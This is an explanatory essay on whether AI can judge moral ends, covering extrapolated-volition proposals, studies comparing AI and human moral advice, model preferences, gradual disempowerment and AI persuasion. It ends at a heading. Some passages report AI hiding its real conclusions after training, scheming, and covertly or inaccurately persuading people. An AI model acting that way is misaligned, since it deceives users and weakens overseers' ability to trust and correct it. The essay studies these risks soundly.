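In the best-known version, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that any short list of moral principles would leave out most of what people care about. An AI that followed such a list might keep everyone safe but take away their liberty. The programmers might also be wrong about morality, and a fixed list would preserve their mistakes.

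Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

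If you were more the person you wish you were, you might not want some of the things you want now. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Growing up together means that the AI should model people arguing with and influencing one another, not the opinions each would form alone.

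The AI would look for extrapolated wishes that many people share. It would weigh how strong and settled a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. If weight were proportional to strength and numbers, each person in the smaller group would have to care more than six times as much.

Yudkowsky would trust an extrapolation less if its result were unpredictable, contradicted itself, or were so distant from people's present views that nobody could explain it to them. He thinks distance should weaken the case for doing something faster than the case for preventing it. If people's far-future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow, that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with it. When the extrapolation is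 too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

Yudkowsky meant this process to be temporary. Its first job would be to work out what process people would want in its place. He argues that this keeps humanity in charge of its own future, though in an unusual sense, because the AI could overrule what people choose today on the grounds that they would come to regret it. Yudkowsky rejects this kind of overruling between people. If someone has heard the argument against their choice and still disagrees, he thinks the choice should stand, because people are too fond of interfering in others' lives to help them. But he thinks an AI with enormous power to grant wishes calls for different precautions. Anyone who believes that people have a right to choose their own ends will find that exception hard to accept.

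He also considers having a person look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. This could stop a disaster, but it could also stop moral progress. Some Americans of 1800, if shown the America of 2000, would have been glad to see slavery gone but appalled by marriages between black and white people. If one of them had been the judge, they might have vetoed that whole future, including the end of slavery.

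Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence discusses another approach, which he calls moral rightness. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the chapter, the AI's goal would be to do what is morally right, and people would rely on its superior abilities to work out what that is. This approach relies on moral realism. Yudkowsky's proposal, extrapolated volition, partly overlaps with it, because extrapolating people's views should reveal any moral argument that would persuade every open-minded human who heard it. The two approaches would differ if there were moral truths that people would reject even after ideal reflection. An AI pursuing moral rightness would act on those truths against everyone's considered wishes, whereas extrapolated volition would miss them.

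### Which idealised self to follow

Learning more can give people new wants, as well as correct their beliefs about how to get what they already want. This makes it harder to extrapolate what they would want if they knew more. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical simulation ends. A hunter-gatherer who learned enough computer science might come to share the scientist's wish, but it is odd to say that he had it all along.

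Carlsmith takes this much further by imagining a version of himself with full information, which would probably need a brain the size of a galaxy. This "Galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, for reasons that the present Carlsmith cannot understand. The patterns aren't conscious, and the closest comparison Galaxy Joe can offer is abstract jazz. He says it would be a terrible mistake to choose a world of happy puppies instead. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may have become an alien with Carlsmith's memories.

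Different ways of idealising a person may give different answers. A trustee who spent a month in a malaria ward and then studied health economics might conclude that the economists' formulas miss what matters. If the same trustee had studied the economics first, the ward might have seemed like one vivid case among thousands. The trustee has the same information either way, so being fully informed doesn't settle which conclusion is right. An AI that chose the order of the lessons could therefore determine which conclusion the trustee reached.

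The first of three ways Carlsmith considers for picking the right procedure is to find one that is best for everybody, whatever they think of it. But any detailed procedure has to include a decision about how much weight to give intuition, simplicity or empathy, and that decision is partly a value judgment.

We might instead use the procedure the person prefers now. But people often have no settled preference among procedures, and any preference they do have might be a mistake. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no false statements, would turn them into an egoist. If the altruist's preferred procedure was to read everything, they would have to accept egoism as their true view.

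That leaves the procedure the person would prefer after being idealised, but this standard is circular and too easy to satisfy. If somebody brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips, you might well approve of the brainwashing afterwards, because you would think it had shown you the value of paperclips.

Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. He wrote that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different outcomes, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He could accept several outcomes as long as each was a good place to live. That reply works if people can recognise a good place to live without the procedure, but then they already have some standard for judging ends that is independent of it.

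Disagreement between a person's possible selves may matter less than it seems, because they could still agree on a lot. Carlsmith doubts that many versions of himself would devote their lives to eating bricks. If nearly every plausible way of idealising the trustees led them to reject some end, that would be a strong reason to reject it, even if different ways led them to pursue different ends instead. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that a predicted "no" should count for more than a predicted "yes". An AI could therefore be more useful for warning the trustees about ends they would regret than for giving them new ones.

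Carlsmith concludes that people have to create some of their values by choosing. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. What the friend would want under certain conditions is one more fact, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. If Carlsmith is right, an AI could describe a trustee's possible future selves in great detail and the trustee would still have a choice to make. Stefan Torges makes a related point in an essay on long-term moral reflection for Forethought, a research organisation, where he writes that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming".

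### Whether AI will be competent at philosophy

All of these proposals need an AI that reasons well about questions with no agreed answer. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argued in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future probably depends on getting many such questions right. People could try to solve them all in advance and build the answers into the AI. They could also try to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning and build that in, but neither approach looks close to succeeding.

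An example from population ethics shows how much can depend on the answer. Someone has to choose between creating 1,000 people whose lives are barely worth living and 100 people whose lives are very good. On the total view, you add up everyone's welfare. On a critical-level view, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold, here 5:

| | 1,000 people with welfare 1 | 100 people with welfare 8 |
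|---|---|---|
| Total view | **1,000 × 1 = 1,000** | 100 × 8 = 800 |
| Critical-level view | 1,000 × (1 − 5) = −4,000 | **100 × (8 − 5) = 300** |

The total view ranks the larger population higher, but the critical-level view ranks it below having no population at all. Philosophers who specialise in the problem still disagree, and an AI that settled on the wrong theory could do great harm even if it carried out its plans perfectly.

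Dai worries in particular that AI's wisdom will fall behind its other abilities. In 2026, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* discussed whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind its skill at coding, mathematics and science. A lag is plausible because developers can train a model on problems whose answers they can check, and philosophy has few such problems.

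Safety training might widen the gap. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that a good philosopher should be unsure what values are, since nobody has settled the question. An AI that was unsure would also have to doubt whether serving human wishes is right, because those wishes might conflict with an objective morality. Developers who train away this doubt might damage the model's reasoning about values in general, or teach it to hide its real conclusions. A reader of the post suggested having one system research philosophy while others follow instructions. That would ease the conflict if the research system needed no ends of its own, but people would still have to judge whether its philosophy was any good.

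Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, putting the odds at about 60% that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AI doesn't find them, the author expects it to come closer than people. The author thinks current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but not as good as doctoral students. Philosophers could train better ones by grading their reasoning, since recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Those models would grade the next generation, and so on.

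A small chance of error at each step would add up. If each generation had a 90% chance of picking out better philosophers than itself, the chance that ten generations in a row would succeed is about 35%. The scheme would be more reliable if later generations could catch earlier mistakes, and less reliable if each one inherited its graders' blind spots.

Bentham's Bulldog prefers a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several very capable AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and put the philosophical questions to whichever did best. This makes the choice of adviser depend on results, but it assumes that ways of reasoning that work well in forecasting also work well in ethics. Simple theories often succeed in physics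 because the physical world is often simple. If Hume is right, there is nothing comparable in ethics for a simple theory to match, so a liking for simplicity would be just another preference.

### Taking a machine's word about ends

Even if an AI did know better, the trustees might have reason not to defer to it. Philosophers have long noticed that deferring about morality seems stranger than deferring about facts. A trustee sounds sensible saying "I believe the vaccine is safe because the immunologists told me so," but not saying "I believe that newborns matter less than four-year-olds because the AI told me so, though I can't see why."

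Alison Hills distinguishes moral knowledge from moral understanding. Understanding means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to draw the right conclusion in a similar case. You can learn from someone else that an act is wrong without understanding why. Hills thinks people have strong reason to aim for understanding, because acting well includes acting for the right reasons.

Her argument is persuasive about a trustee's character but weaker about how the foundation should spend its money. A child with malaria gains nothing from a trustee's moral understanding if the trustee uses it to reach the wrong answer. When a mistake would harm other people, and the trustees have good reason to think the AI is more reliable, it could be self-indulgent of them to insist on seeing the point for themselves.

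Sarah McGrath has argued that moral realists need to explain why deferring to someone else's moral judgment seems strange, because if there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others. It may seem strange partly because we cannot check moral experts the way we check other experts. You can compare a weather forecaster's record with the weather, but you have no independent list of moral facts to compare with an adviser's answers. If you judge the adviser by your own moral views, you will mark it down wherever it disagrees with you, which is where you would most need its help.

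Deferring to the AI would also mean something different on each account. On Hume's view, there is no fact about which final ends are right, so the trustees could defer only on factual questions, including what they already want. On the idealised-preference view, they would be trusting the AI's predictions about themselves, and a record of successful short-range predictions would give some support to longer-range ones. A Kantian would want the trustees to understand the AI's reasoning and accept it for themselves. The realist view is the only one on which they could have reason to adopt an end they would never have come to want, and in that case they would have the least evidence that the AI was right.

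Bostrom has defended a general rule of deferring to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. People rarely heed expert testimony on moral questions, so better advice might not change what they do. Bentham's Bulldog would first require strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. They would also have to be willing to change their values for good reasons and have succeeded with smaller decisions, such as running a company.

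Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if there are no moral facts, AI should follow a compromise among the moral theories people would reach on ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would end up accepting the total view, that view would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament. But Carlsmith's problem also applies here, because the number of seats each theory gets depends on how the AI idealises the voters.

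There is a good argument for deferring to AI if you are undecided about your values. If different ways of reflecting all lead to one answer, you gain by following it, and if they don't, no answer is better than another, so you lose nothing. The argument doesn't fit a trustee who has thought hard about brain damage and cares deeply about preventing it, because following the AI's procedure might lead them to give up that goal for reasons that carry no special authority.

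The trustees could still use an AI's moral advice without simply obeying it. If it told them that they were neglecting brain damage, they could ask for its reasons, look at the cases again, and put off anything they could not undo. They would have more reason to rely on its word alone if it had often changed their minds with arguments they still accepted years later. But a very persuasive adviser could build the same record without being right.

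### What evidence could decide

Experiments could test part of this dispute. Researchers could ask several hundred people to spend a month reading and arguing about how to compare deaths with disabilities, and randomly vary the reading order and who argues with whom. If the groups began far apart and ended close together, that would count against Carlsmith's worry, at least for a month's reflection. If an AI predicted each person's final view better than that person did, it would show the ability that the idealised-preference view requires.

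Dai's conflict can also be tested. Researchers could give a model the same arguments before and after its safety training. Some arguments would question whether AI should serve human wishes, and others would be equally difficult but unrelated to AI. Some of each kind would contain a planted error. If training made the model worse at finding the errors in the arguments about AI but not in the others, that would support Dai.

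No such result would show which of the four accounts is true. If everyone who reflected came to value the same things, a realist could say they had discovered a fact, and a follower of Hume could say people have similar feelings. If they stayed divided, the realist could say some of them were still mistaken. Evidence about evolution might likewise explain why parents favour their own children, but whether that explanation discredits the preference is a philosophical question. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point about the idealised-preference view. Even if we could check what people would want on reflection, we could not check whether that is all that makes an end right.

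When the accounts agree, the trustees can act without deciding which is right. If they have ignored brain damage only because nobody showed them how common it is, and they would care once they knew, an AI that shows them the figures helps them on both Hume's view and Parfit's. But if they have thought about the figures for years and still count only deaths, Hume would find no mistake for the AI to correct, while Parfit might say they are wrong.

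## Experiments comparing AI and human moral judgment

Researchers have compared the moral judgments of AI and people without settling whether Hume or Parfit is right. Suppose the malaria foundation's trustees ask an AI how much brain damage should count. They may like its advice, and a professional ethicist might agree with it, but the AI could still be wrong about what matters. Most experiments measure which advice people like, and some measure whether the AI agrees with experts. A few can show that an AI is wrong, but none can show directly that it is right.

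### Advice that people like

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) had 900 people rate his advice and GPT-4o's. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder adds that the study used 50 dilemmas and found no significant difference in nuance.

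The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people who read quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time. People did like the AI's advice, but his objection weakens the inference that the advice was better.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) ran a similar comparison with more expert judges. They used 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of his replies as a style to imitate. The 187 participants included business students and a small panel of academics and clergy, and nobody knew who had written which answer. Participants rated the two advisers about equally useful on a seven-point scale. When they had to choose, they picked the AI's advice 57% of the time.

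The experts picked the AI 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this kind of choice. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%, so the study can't show which adviser experts prefer.

Meincke and colleagues then asked 642 other people to choose between a human expert and an AI, and varied what they saw first:

| What participants saw | Chose the human |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 72.6% |
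| Both answers, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 46.3% |

Naming the sources changed about 7% of the choices, although the answers were the same. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) had found something similar with 230 people, who generally preferred the models' moral judgments but agreed less with those they believed a machine had written.

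This line of research goes back to a proposal in 2000 to test whether people can tell a machine's moral judgments from a person's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults rate moral explanations without knowing their source. The raters thought GPT-4's explanations were more rational, trustworthy and intelligent than the human ones, but afterwards they could usually tell which were which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that undergraduates wrote the human explanations and argues that GPT-4's writing style explains its high ratings, which would mean the test mostly compared writing skill.

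### Grading the reasons

An adviser can reach a good verdict for bad reasons, so newer tests also grade the reasoning. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) splits moral skill into five parts: noticing what matters in a situation, weighting it, explaining why it matters, reaching a conclusion, and recognising what else one would need to know. In the first experiment, 590 people compared answers to 12 short cases from earlier research. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any skill, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each case. GPT-4o had the largest lead in noticing what matters, which implies that people would prefer its answer to the human one on this skill about 58% of the time.

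In the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new cases that buried the morally important facts among irrelevant ones. Several models now did significantly worse than people at finding those facts. The foundation's files are more like these cases than those in the first experiment, because nobody has marked the important facts in them, such as a trial report's mention of mothers losing weeks of wages.

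*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) used an expert-written checklist instead of popular ratings to evaluate moral reasoning. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion describes something that good reasoning should include or avoid, and a language model checks whether an answer meets it. On average, the reasoning of the 14 models tested met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about how conflicting considerations fit together.

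A score of 48% is not far below what experts achieved. Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, and this reasoning scored only about 0.53 to 0.55 on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1. Hardly anyone can cover more than 20 separate points in an answer that short.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, therefore had the models write checklists, as the experts had done. On 100 of the dilemmas, checklists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the experts' checklists contained, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. The models also raised many considerations that the experts had left out.

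However, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%. If it does nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.6, this test probably measures how well a model can list considerations, which is easier than weighing them. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish the knowledge needed to cover a checklist from the ability to organise that knowledge into a reasonable answer. Almost any adviser could tell the trustees that both deaths and brain damage matter, but the trustees need to know how many cases of brain damage are as bad as one death.

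### Why agreement is not enough

An AI can agree with people about which acts are worse and still misjudge how much worse they are. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. For example, if people rate three acts at 3, 5 and 7 out of 10 and a model rates them at 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect even though the model exaggerates every difference.

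Whether an AI agrees with experts also depends on which expert one asks. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned to predict the verdicts of one medical ethicist. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about principles as well as cases. A program that copies an expert also picks up the expert's mistakes, as with research taste.

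Human experts face the same problem. Readers trust Appiah because his advice seems wise to them and because other philosophers respect his work. An eighteenth-century moralist who defended slavery could also have pleased his readers and agreed with many of his colleagues.

A better reason to trust an adviser, human or AI, might be that the answers don't change when something irrelevant changes.

### Whether the answers stay the same

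Consistency tests can expose mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), swapping the order of two options reversed a model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas. Unless the options were equally good, one of the two verdicts was wrong in each of these cases, so at least 7% of the model's answers were wrong.

Training the model on moral arguments that it graded itself cut the reversals to 6.6%. But the trained model also went along with the user's framing of a problem more often, in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. An adviser can also be consistent without having good judgment, for example by always telling the trustees that only deaths count.

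How often a model changes its moral verdict depends on what is changed in the prompt. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models answered the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. In a smaller sample, the models gave the same verdict only about two-thirds of the time when the researchers moved the instructions or asked for the explanation before the verdict.

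A change of narrator may sometimes be a good reason to change a verdict, since people leave things out when they tell their own story. A verdict that depends on where the instructions appear is harder to defend. Simple rewording may have little effect on newer models' verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models each gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

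*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models weigh values in a stable order. If a model rates cruelty as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than disobedience, it should rate cruelty as worse than disobedience. Otherwise no ranking can describe its choices. The study gave five models 12 sets of such comparisons each. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices followed a single ranking at least half the time on every pair. They did so at least nine times out of ten in only eight sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 cases.

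These models answered without reasoning first, so the result may understate what they can do. Wasson and colleagues also note that people show similar order effects. A fair comparison would give the trustees the same questions in both orders.

### Whether models have preferences of their own

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) brought to prominence the idea that models hold stable values of their own. They asked 23 models to choose between possible states of the world, presented in pairs drawn from a set of 500. For each model, they fitted a number, or utility, to each state so that higher numbers predicted the model's choices. The utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1% of the time.

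Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how models trade off lives. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* people:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Suppose *a* is 1 for both countries, while *b* is 0 for the United States and 2.3 for Japan. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues reported roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o. But if the gap in *b* were 0.7, the rate would be only two to one, so a small shift in the fitted utilities can change the rate a lot.

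The wording of the question could easily cause such a shift. The model was asked which state of the world it would prefer, but wasn't told that choosing one group meant letting the other die, so it may have been comparing two pieces of good news.

Another problem is that averaging can hide inconsistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Suppose a model calls physical harm worse than disloyalty 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other. The average of 60% looks like a mild, settled preference, but the model's preference reversed when the order changed. When Wasson and colleagues averaged their own data across both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models seemed to have clear and very similar rankings. For three of them, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

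Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, replicated the finding of coherent choices in seven models, with the fitted utilities predicting 94% of new choices. They then tested whether the models would do better work for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote an entry for a competition, and if it won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Judges who didn't know which outcome an entry was for preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well improved their work 77% of the time.

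This offers the malaria foundation only limited reassurance. A bias can affect a model's advice even if it never makes the model try harder. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' advice about donations followed their preferences. Asking a model about its values may not reveal the bias either. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that models' choices under uncertainty predicted what they did much better than their stated preferences did.

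Models can also be inconsistent when they estimate other people's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If the answer is $30 for one item and $20 for another, the person should want $10 to swap the first for the second. The models' answers often didn't add up in this way, which is a reason to be cautious about using AI to predict the trustees' idealised preferences.

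### Where the values come from

As models get larger, their choices become more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because companies train them on much of the same text. Most models clustered together and leaned left on 150 American policy proposals, but the politicians they were compared with were simulated by a language model.

Training text may also favour some moral traditions. When Chiu and colleagues told models to reason within a particular theory, the models met about 65% of the criteria for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, but 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics. Dillion and colleagues cite earlier studies that found models matched the moral views of non-Western populations less closely.

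The human standard is similarly skewed. About 89% of the experts who wrote the *MoReBench* criteria came from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. A model that agreed with them perfectly might still weigh family duties or religious practice very differently than a mother in a malarial district would.

Developers' choices also matter, sometimes in ways that perhaps nobody intended. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two classic dilemmas to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. On whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people, GPT-4o's answer was yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini's was yes 99.2% of the time. On whether to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, GPT-4o's answer was never yes, while o1-mini's was yes 40.1% of the time. A foundation that uses a model for moral advice could get different advice after a software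 upgrade without noticing the change.

Developers can also shift a model's values deliberately, though someone has to decide whose preferences the model should match. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations the training had not covered.

Researchers can compare models from different companies and countries to separate the influence of developers from that of shared training text. The Center for AI Safety now does this for recent American and Chinese models in its *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, asking them which of two people, companies or countries they would rather see gain influence.

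### Findings that should change minds

A sceptic should take AI's moral advice more seriously if it led experts to correct themselves. Researchers could ask ethicists and affected parents to write down their judgments of real, unedited decisions from the foundation's files, then read arguments by AI and by other people, all rewritten in the same plain style. The sceptic would struggle to account for the result if the AI's arguments changed far more minds than the human ones, and if people still accepted those arguments a year later and could explain them in their own words.

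Because AI can be very persuasive, the researchers would also need to have it argue for the opposite conclusion in half the cases. If it persuaded as many people whichever side it took, it would have shown that it is good at persuading people, but not that it has moral insight.

Enthusiasts for AI moral judgment should become less confident if people stopped preferring AI advice once it was written in the same style as the human advice. Their confidence should fall further if the strongest models, given plenty of time to reason, still ranked diseases differently depending on which child's story came first, or missed things in the files that parents noticed at once. Human experts would have to take the same tests, because an AI that reversed a tenth of its verdicts might still be more consistent than the board.

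## Whether people would keep the role if AI did it better

If an AI passes all these tests and sets the malaria foundation's priorities better than the trustees do, the trustees might keep the job anyway, vote to hand it over, or gradually stop doing it while formally still holding it. Whether they should keep it is a separate question.

Someone has formal control over a goal if the rules let them decide it. They have effective control if wanting something different would have changed the goal. The trustees could lose effective control without any change to the foundation's rules.

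### Competition

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. They observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have a less visible influence, because the systems need their work. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and on soldiers who can refuse orders has to keep both groups reasonably content.

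If AI does the work instead, people have less influence as workers and as consumers. Strikes have no force if nobody needs the strikers, and people without wages have little spending to withhold in a boycott. AI can also supply more of the harmful things a system already rewards, such as addictive entertainment. Losses of influence spread from one area to another, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby for rules that let them replace more. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up unable to influence what happens, or even to secure what they need to live.

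Competition makes the process hard to refuse. A company whose managers insist on approving every investment may lose to one that lets AI decide, since companies can copy AI systems and run them day and night. As people come to expect automation, they also have less reason to train for the work, so the human alternative gets worse. If the foundation expects AI to rank diseases in five years, it may not hire the young analysts who would have learned to do it.

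This can happen without any manager changing their mind about who should decide, and how quickly it happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose companies that let AI set their direction start with a tenth of an industry and grow 10% a year, while companies that wait for people to decide grow 5%. The first group will have half the industry after about 47 years. If the first group grows 35% a year instead, it will have half in less than nine years.

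But competition removes only organisations that shrink when they fall behind. A foundation with a large endowment could spend a century working on the wrong diseases without losing its money to a rival. A charity that depends on donations is more exposed to competition, and a company is even more exposed. Kulveit and colleagues think states face similar pressure from military and economic rivals.

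Competition also puts more pressure on how people pursue goals than on which goals they choose. A company that lets AI pick its investments is still pursuing profit, which its market more or less requires. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues' argument that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". If so, competition could leave little room for anyone, including AI, to choose goals.

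*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this paper and a similar one, points out that such accounts combine a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination needs defending, because AI depends on power stations, chip factories, investors and voters who accept data centres. If millions of people lost their incomes, they might stop accepting data centres. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people's economic, political and cultural influence would weaken together, so the backlash might come too late. They agree that people can still intervene now. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people would notice the loss while they still had the power to reverse it.

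### Assistants that act before anyone asks

People may also hand over choices to save themselves trouble, even if no rival is forcing them to. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes Dots as assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and "find ways to help before you ask". One might find that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and prepare a refund request. Another might watch for flats within its user's budget, or rearrange shifts at a volunteer event.

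Dots launched in September 2026 for subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan only. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan in December and that they can now sign in to websites. Meta has a competing assistant called Muse (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*), so both companies have reason to make their assistants take on more tasks.

Users keep formal control over many of these actions. The refund request and purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature both need the user's approval. But the assistant has already influenced what the user thinks about that day. If a similar assistant suggested which grants the malaria foundation should renew, the trustees could reject any of them and still never ask whether malaria was the right disease to work on.

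Approval also becomes less worthwhile as assistants improve. Suppose checking a proposal costs you *c* in time, you would reject a share *p* of proposals, and approving a bad one costs you *L* on average. Checking is worth the trouble only if

*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c*/*p*

If checking a proposal takes ten minutes of your time, worth $5, and you would reject one proposal in 50, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than $250. If the assistant improves until you would reject only one in 1,000, the threshold rises to $5,000. So a sensible person would approve more and more proposals without checking them, but would still examine the largest decisions. That fits Drexler's expectation that people will keep the biggest choices, but a year of small choices can also commit a person or a foundation to a direction.

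### Influence on what people want

The trustees would have no reason to object to an AI's priorities if it had persuaded them to want the same things. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again.

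AI shifted people's views 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. AI also shifted views 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

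The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can provide. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to think a persuader was lying when more of its claims were inaccurate. An adviser that gave the trustees forty claims about malaria could therefore persuade them even if ten were wrong.

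When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether an AI could change people's minds without their noticing. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

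Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't make anyone listen to an argument. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared outside them. But the finding is less reassuring about goals. A board that asks an AI which disease to fund has chosen to have an open conversation, the kind that persuaded people. The covert chatbot could also argue its case only when one policy came up, whereas an assistant that helps run someone's life can bring up their priorities every day. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of months of open advice would accumulate or keep fading.

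People can be persuaded without losing control of their decisions. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. But people may not have the time or knowledge to inspect those reasons. Disclosing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may help a little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was trying to.

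### Legal duties of human decision

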